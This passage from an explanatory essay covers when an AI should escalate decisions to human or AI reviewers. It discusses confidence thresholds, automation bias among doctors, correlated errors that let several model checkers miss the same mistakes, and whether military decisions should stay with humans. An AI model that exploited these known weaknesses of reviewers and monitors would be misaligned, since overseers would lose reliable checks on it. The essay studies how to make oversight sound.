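where *p* is the AI's chance of being right, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the review. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace research on models that can decline to answer back to 1970. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the rule as a threshold. The AI should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*/*L*.

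Suppose a pharmacist's check of a dose costs $10 and a wrong dose typically does $10,000 of harm. The AI should then skip the check only if it is more than 99.9% sure of the dose. If it is 99% sure, the expected loss from skipping the check is $100 and it should ask, but at 99.95% the expected loss is $5 and it should go ahead. If the wrong dose would kill the patient, and we value a life at $13 million, the AI should ask unless its chance of error is below 1 in 1.3 million.

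This assumes that the pharmacist is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's errors, which lowers the threshold to *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the reviewer's chance of being right. If the pharmacist is right 99.5% of the time, an AI that is 99.7% sure of a decision that would lose $10,000 if wrong should keep it. Acting alone has an expected loss of $30, while handing over costs $10 for the review and $50 in expected errors. This formula applies when the pharmacist's decision replaces the AI's. A pharmacist who compares both answers and investigates any difference could do better than either the AI or the pharmacist deciding alone.

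Both versions of the rule depend on the AI's estimate of its own chance of error. A steady bias is fairly easy to correct. If an AI always reports a tenth of its true chance of error, the hospital can multiply its figures by ten. But the rule fails badly when the AI is overconfident in exactly the cases where it is wrong.

Suppose the AI sets 10,000 doses and gets 100 wrong. It marks 500 doses as doubtful, and these contain 20 of the errors. For each of the other 9,500, it reports a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, which implies about one error in total, but there are 80. The rule sends the 500 doubtful doses to the pharmacist, who catches the 20 errors for $5,000. The other 80 reach patients and do $800,000 of harm. Checking every dose would have cost only $100,000. A slightly stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the AI reports the same chance of error for all 9,500.

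A partial remedy is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data, regardless of the AI's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar cases, which such a filter can catch, from ambiguous ones, where the data don't determine the answer. The filter would stop a dosing system trained on adults from setting a newborn's dose. It probably wouldn't catch a weight of 150 that a nurse entered in pounds instead of kilograms, because some adults weigh 150 kilograms.

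DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models apply the rule to tasks such as predicting which loans a lender approved. Most models overestimated their own accuracy, and they differed greatly in the accuracy they required before acting alone. Training fixed much of this. After one small model had practiced working out the expected costs step by step, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task it hadn't practiced. But the researchers had told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When it had to estimate that figure itself, it chose correctly about 84% of the time. An AI can evidently learn to calculate when to ask for help, but it still needs a good estimate of its own accuracy.

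### How well do people check an AI?

Once the AI asks for a check, the person or second AI it asks has to give a better answer than it would have. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

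| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

So AI helped people, but on average the better of the two did better alone than both did together. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the same setup was used for identifying birds in photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

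This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review, because an AI is most likely to be given a high-stakes job when it does that job better than people. But the experiments are fairly old, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still save lives by catching the worst errors.

A common reason for poor reviews is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors got suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases, and these doctors scored 14 percentage points lower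 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from those three cases, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on them.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%. If the very experienced radiologists had been the safety check for a real system, they would have missed more than half of its errors.

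The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice. Real reviewers might do even worse, because someone who checks an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases will typically approve hundreds of good answers before seeing a bad one, and staying suspicious for that long is hard.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found that many of the studies showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. But the two medical experiments suggest that expertise doesn't reliably remove it.

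### What makes people better reviewers?

People check more when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch, but they can also increase it.

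In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Seeing only a diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities brought no clear improvement.

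The list also seems to have made it harder for radiologists to reject the AI's errors. When the AI's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed the AI 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning. The AI was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, so the two groups weren't perfectly comparable, but the advantage of seeing the reasoning remained when the researchers allowed for this.

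A warning about the particular case can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of its advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light seems more useful, since a busy doctor can use it to decide which advice to check.

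Another method is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among measures that reduce over-reliance. A pharmacist who has already worked out a dose of 50 mg will notice if the AI ordered 110 mg. But the hospital then pays for the whole job twice, so it can probably afford this only for the most dangerous drugs.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

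A second AI is cheaper than a pharmacist and does not get bored. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that some British business leaders already use one AI to check another. How much this helps depends on whether the two AIs make the same mistakes.

If two checkers each miss 1 error in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But suppose they share some misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

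$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each checker misses an error and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If a tenth of their misses share a cause, *ρ* is 0.1, and

$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.00109,$$

or about 1 in 900. The second checker still helps a lot, but the pair is eleven times worse than it looks on paper.

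Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Two sensors on an airliner protect against a fault in one of them, but ice can block both. Adding checkers doesn't solve the problem if the shared cause defeats all of them. A third checker that misses 1 error in 100 would improve the overall failure rate only from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000, and a hundred more would not lower it further.

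Language models share a lot of errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

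That last result matters because better checkers may be less independent. Suppose two AIs improve so that each misses 1 error in 200 instead of 1 in 100, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Together they now miss about 1 error in 660, more than they did before.

Later studies found the same problem in larger groups. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A hospital that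 tested its checkers only in pairs could therefore badly underestimate how often they would all fail on the same case.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose it.

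Some of this overlap may come from faulty tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same mistake. Many models also get the same hard questions wrong, though Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap. The models in these studies fail far more often than 1 time in 100, and nobody knows whether their rarer failures overlap as much.

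Choosing different models helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models that researchers picked for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than equally capable groups. On one set of hard science questions, the diverse groups got 7.3 in 100 wrong instead of 9.3. But buying models from different companies may not be enough, because Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim.

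Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both models, at different times, about two contradictory statements, such as "this dose is above the safe limit" and "this dose is within the safe limit". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both consistently label a dangerous dose safe, the test misses the error.

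A strict checker has the opposite fault of rejecting correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models could catch most errors in proofs, but the instructions that made them good at this also led them to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. A dose checker with the same error rate would raise up to 3,700 false alarms in every 10,000 correct doses, and the pharmacists would soon learn to ignore it.

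People seem to be more useful partners for an AI than another AI is, because they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which groups of people and AIs together were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. This fits with the earlier findings if accuracy depends on how people and AIs combine their answers, since a doctor who has just read the AI's diagnosis is no longer a very independent check on it.

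A check that uses different information is better still. If the weight in a patient's record is wrong, two AIs and a pharmacist who all rely on that record will get the dose wrong. Even a simple scale built into the patient's bed would catch the error, because it measures the weight directly.

### Too fast or too complicated to check

Review takes time, which the simple rule leaves out. If *d* is the expected harm from the delay, the AI should hand over only when

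$$(1-p) \times L > c + d.$$

If every 20 seconds of delay causes 3 more deaths a year, as in the ambulance example, a one-minute review of every call would cause about 9 more deaths and prevent at most 2 deaths from error. The same calculation applies to slower decisions. If infections double every three days, a government that spends six days reviewing an AI's plan for an epidemic will start with four times as many infections.

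Reviewers also run out of time when an AI produces a lot of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that running more AI agents doesn't increase the capacity for human review. One pharmacist checking 100,000 prescriptions a year would have about a minute for each, and would probably approve nearly everything.

Some decisions leave no time for any review. A person can't approve an AI's actions a thousand times a second, and Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct its software within three seconds shows the danger of relying on people to step in that quickly. People can still set limits beforehand, such as how far a dam's gates may open in an hour, and examine a sample of decisions afterwards. With a limit set in advance, nobody has to recognize the mistake while it is happening.

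Complexity is a different problem, because more time may not solve it. If an AI's epidemic plan contains thousands of connected choices, a minister who reads it for a week may still be judging mainly whether it sounds sensible. Checking works best for a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line, however hard the proof was to find, but no program can check in this way whether closing schools will save lives. The minister can still ask the AI to separate the claims that experts can verify from those they must take on trust, and can try the plan in one district first if the disease allows it.

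### Should some decisions always belong to people?

Some people would keep certain decisions for humans even if an AI made fewer errors, and the US and Chinese governments have said something similar about war. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

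These statements are weak commitments. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that none of the written statements released after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The main argument for reserving such decisions for people is accountability. A general who bombs a hospital by mistake may have to explain the decision to an inquiry, and can lose a career or go to prison. This gives the general a reason to be careful and gives the victims' families someone who must answer to them. We can switch off an AI that makes the same mistake, but few families would regard that as justice.

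There is also very little evidence that an AI would make fewer errors than people in the decisions that matter most. There have been too few nuclear crises, for example, to compare the two. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a warning that American missiles were on their way and correctly judged it to be a false alarm. One case doesn't show that people are generally better at such decisions, but it does show why a second kind of judgment is worth having when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

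The case against reserving decisions for people, whatever the error rate, is that doing so can cause more deaths. Suppose doctors make 10 fatal errors in every 100,000 decisions of some kind and an AI makes 2. Reserving those decisions for doctors would then kill 8 more people per 100,000 decisions. It is hard to see why patients would accept those deaths for the sake of accountability, since most would rather live than have someone to blame. The law can also hold the people who chose and deployed the AI responsible, as Ayres and Balkin propose. In war, a rule that a person must approve every shot could get a ship's crew killed if they have only ten seconds to stop an incoming missile.

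Requiring human approval can also make accountability worse. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a strike that an AI recommends will usually approve it and take the blame if it is wrong, while the system's designers escape blame. *From model failure to system harm* cites work on medical oversight which argues that a doctor's presence isn't enough without the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene. A soldier approving a strike surely needs all three as well.

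The case for reserving a decision for a person is strong when the decision is rare, could kill many people, and can wait while somebody thinks. Starting a nuclear war meets all of these conditions, and nobody can measure an AI's error rate at it well enough to justify handing it over. Setting drug doses meets none of them once a hospital has a long record to go by. The need for approval can also apply in only one direction. A person should have to approve a nuclear launch, but an AI that detects a false alarm shouldn't need permission to warn everyone. For their approval to be an independent check, the officers should assess the evidence before they see the AI's recommendation, and at least some of that evidence should come from sensors the AI doesn't use.
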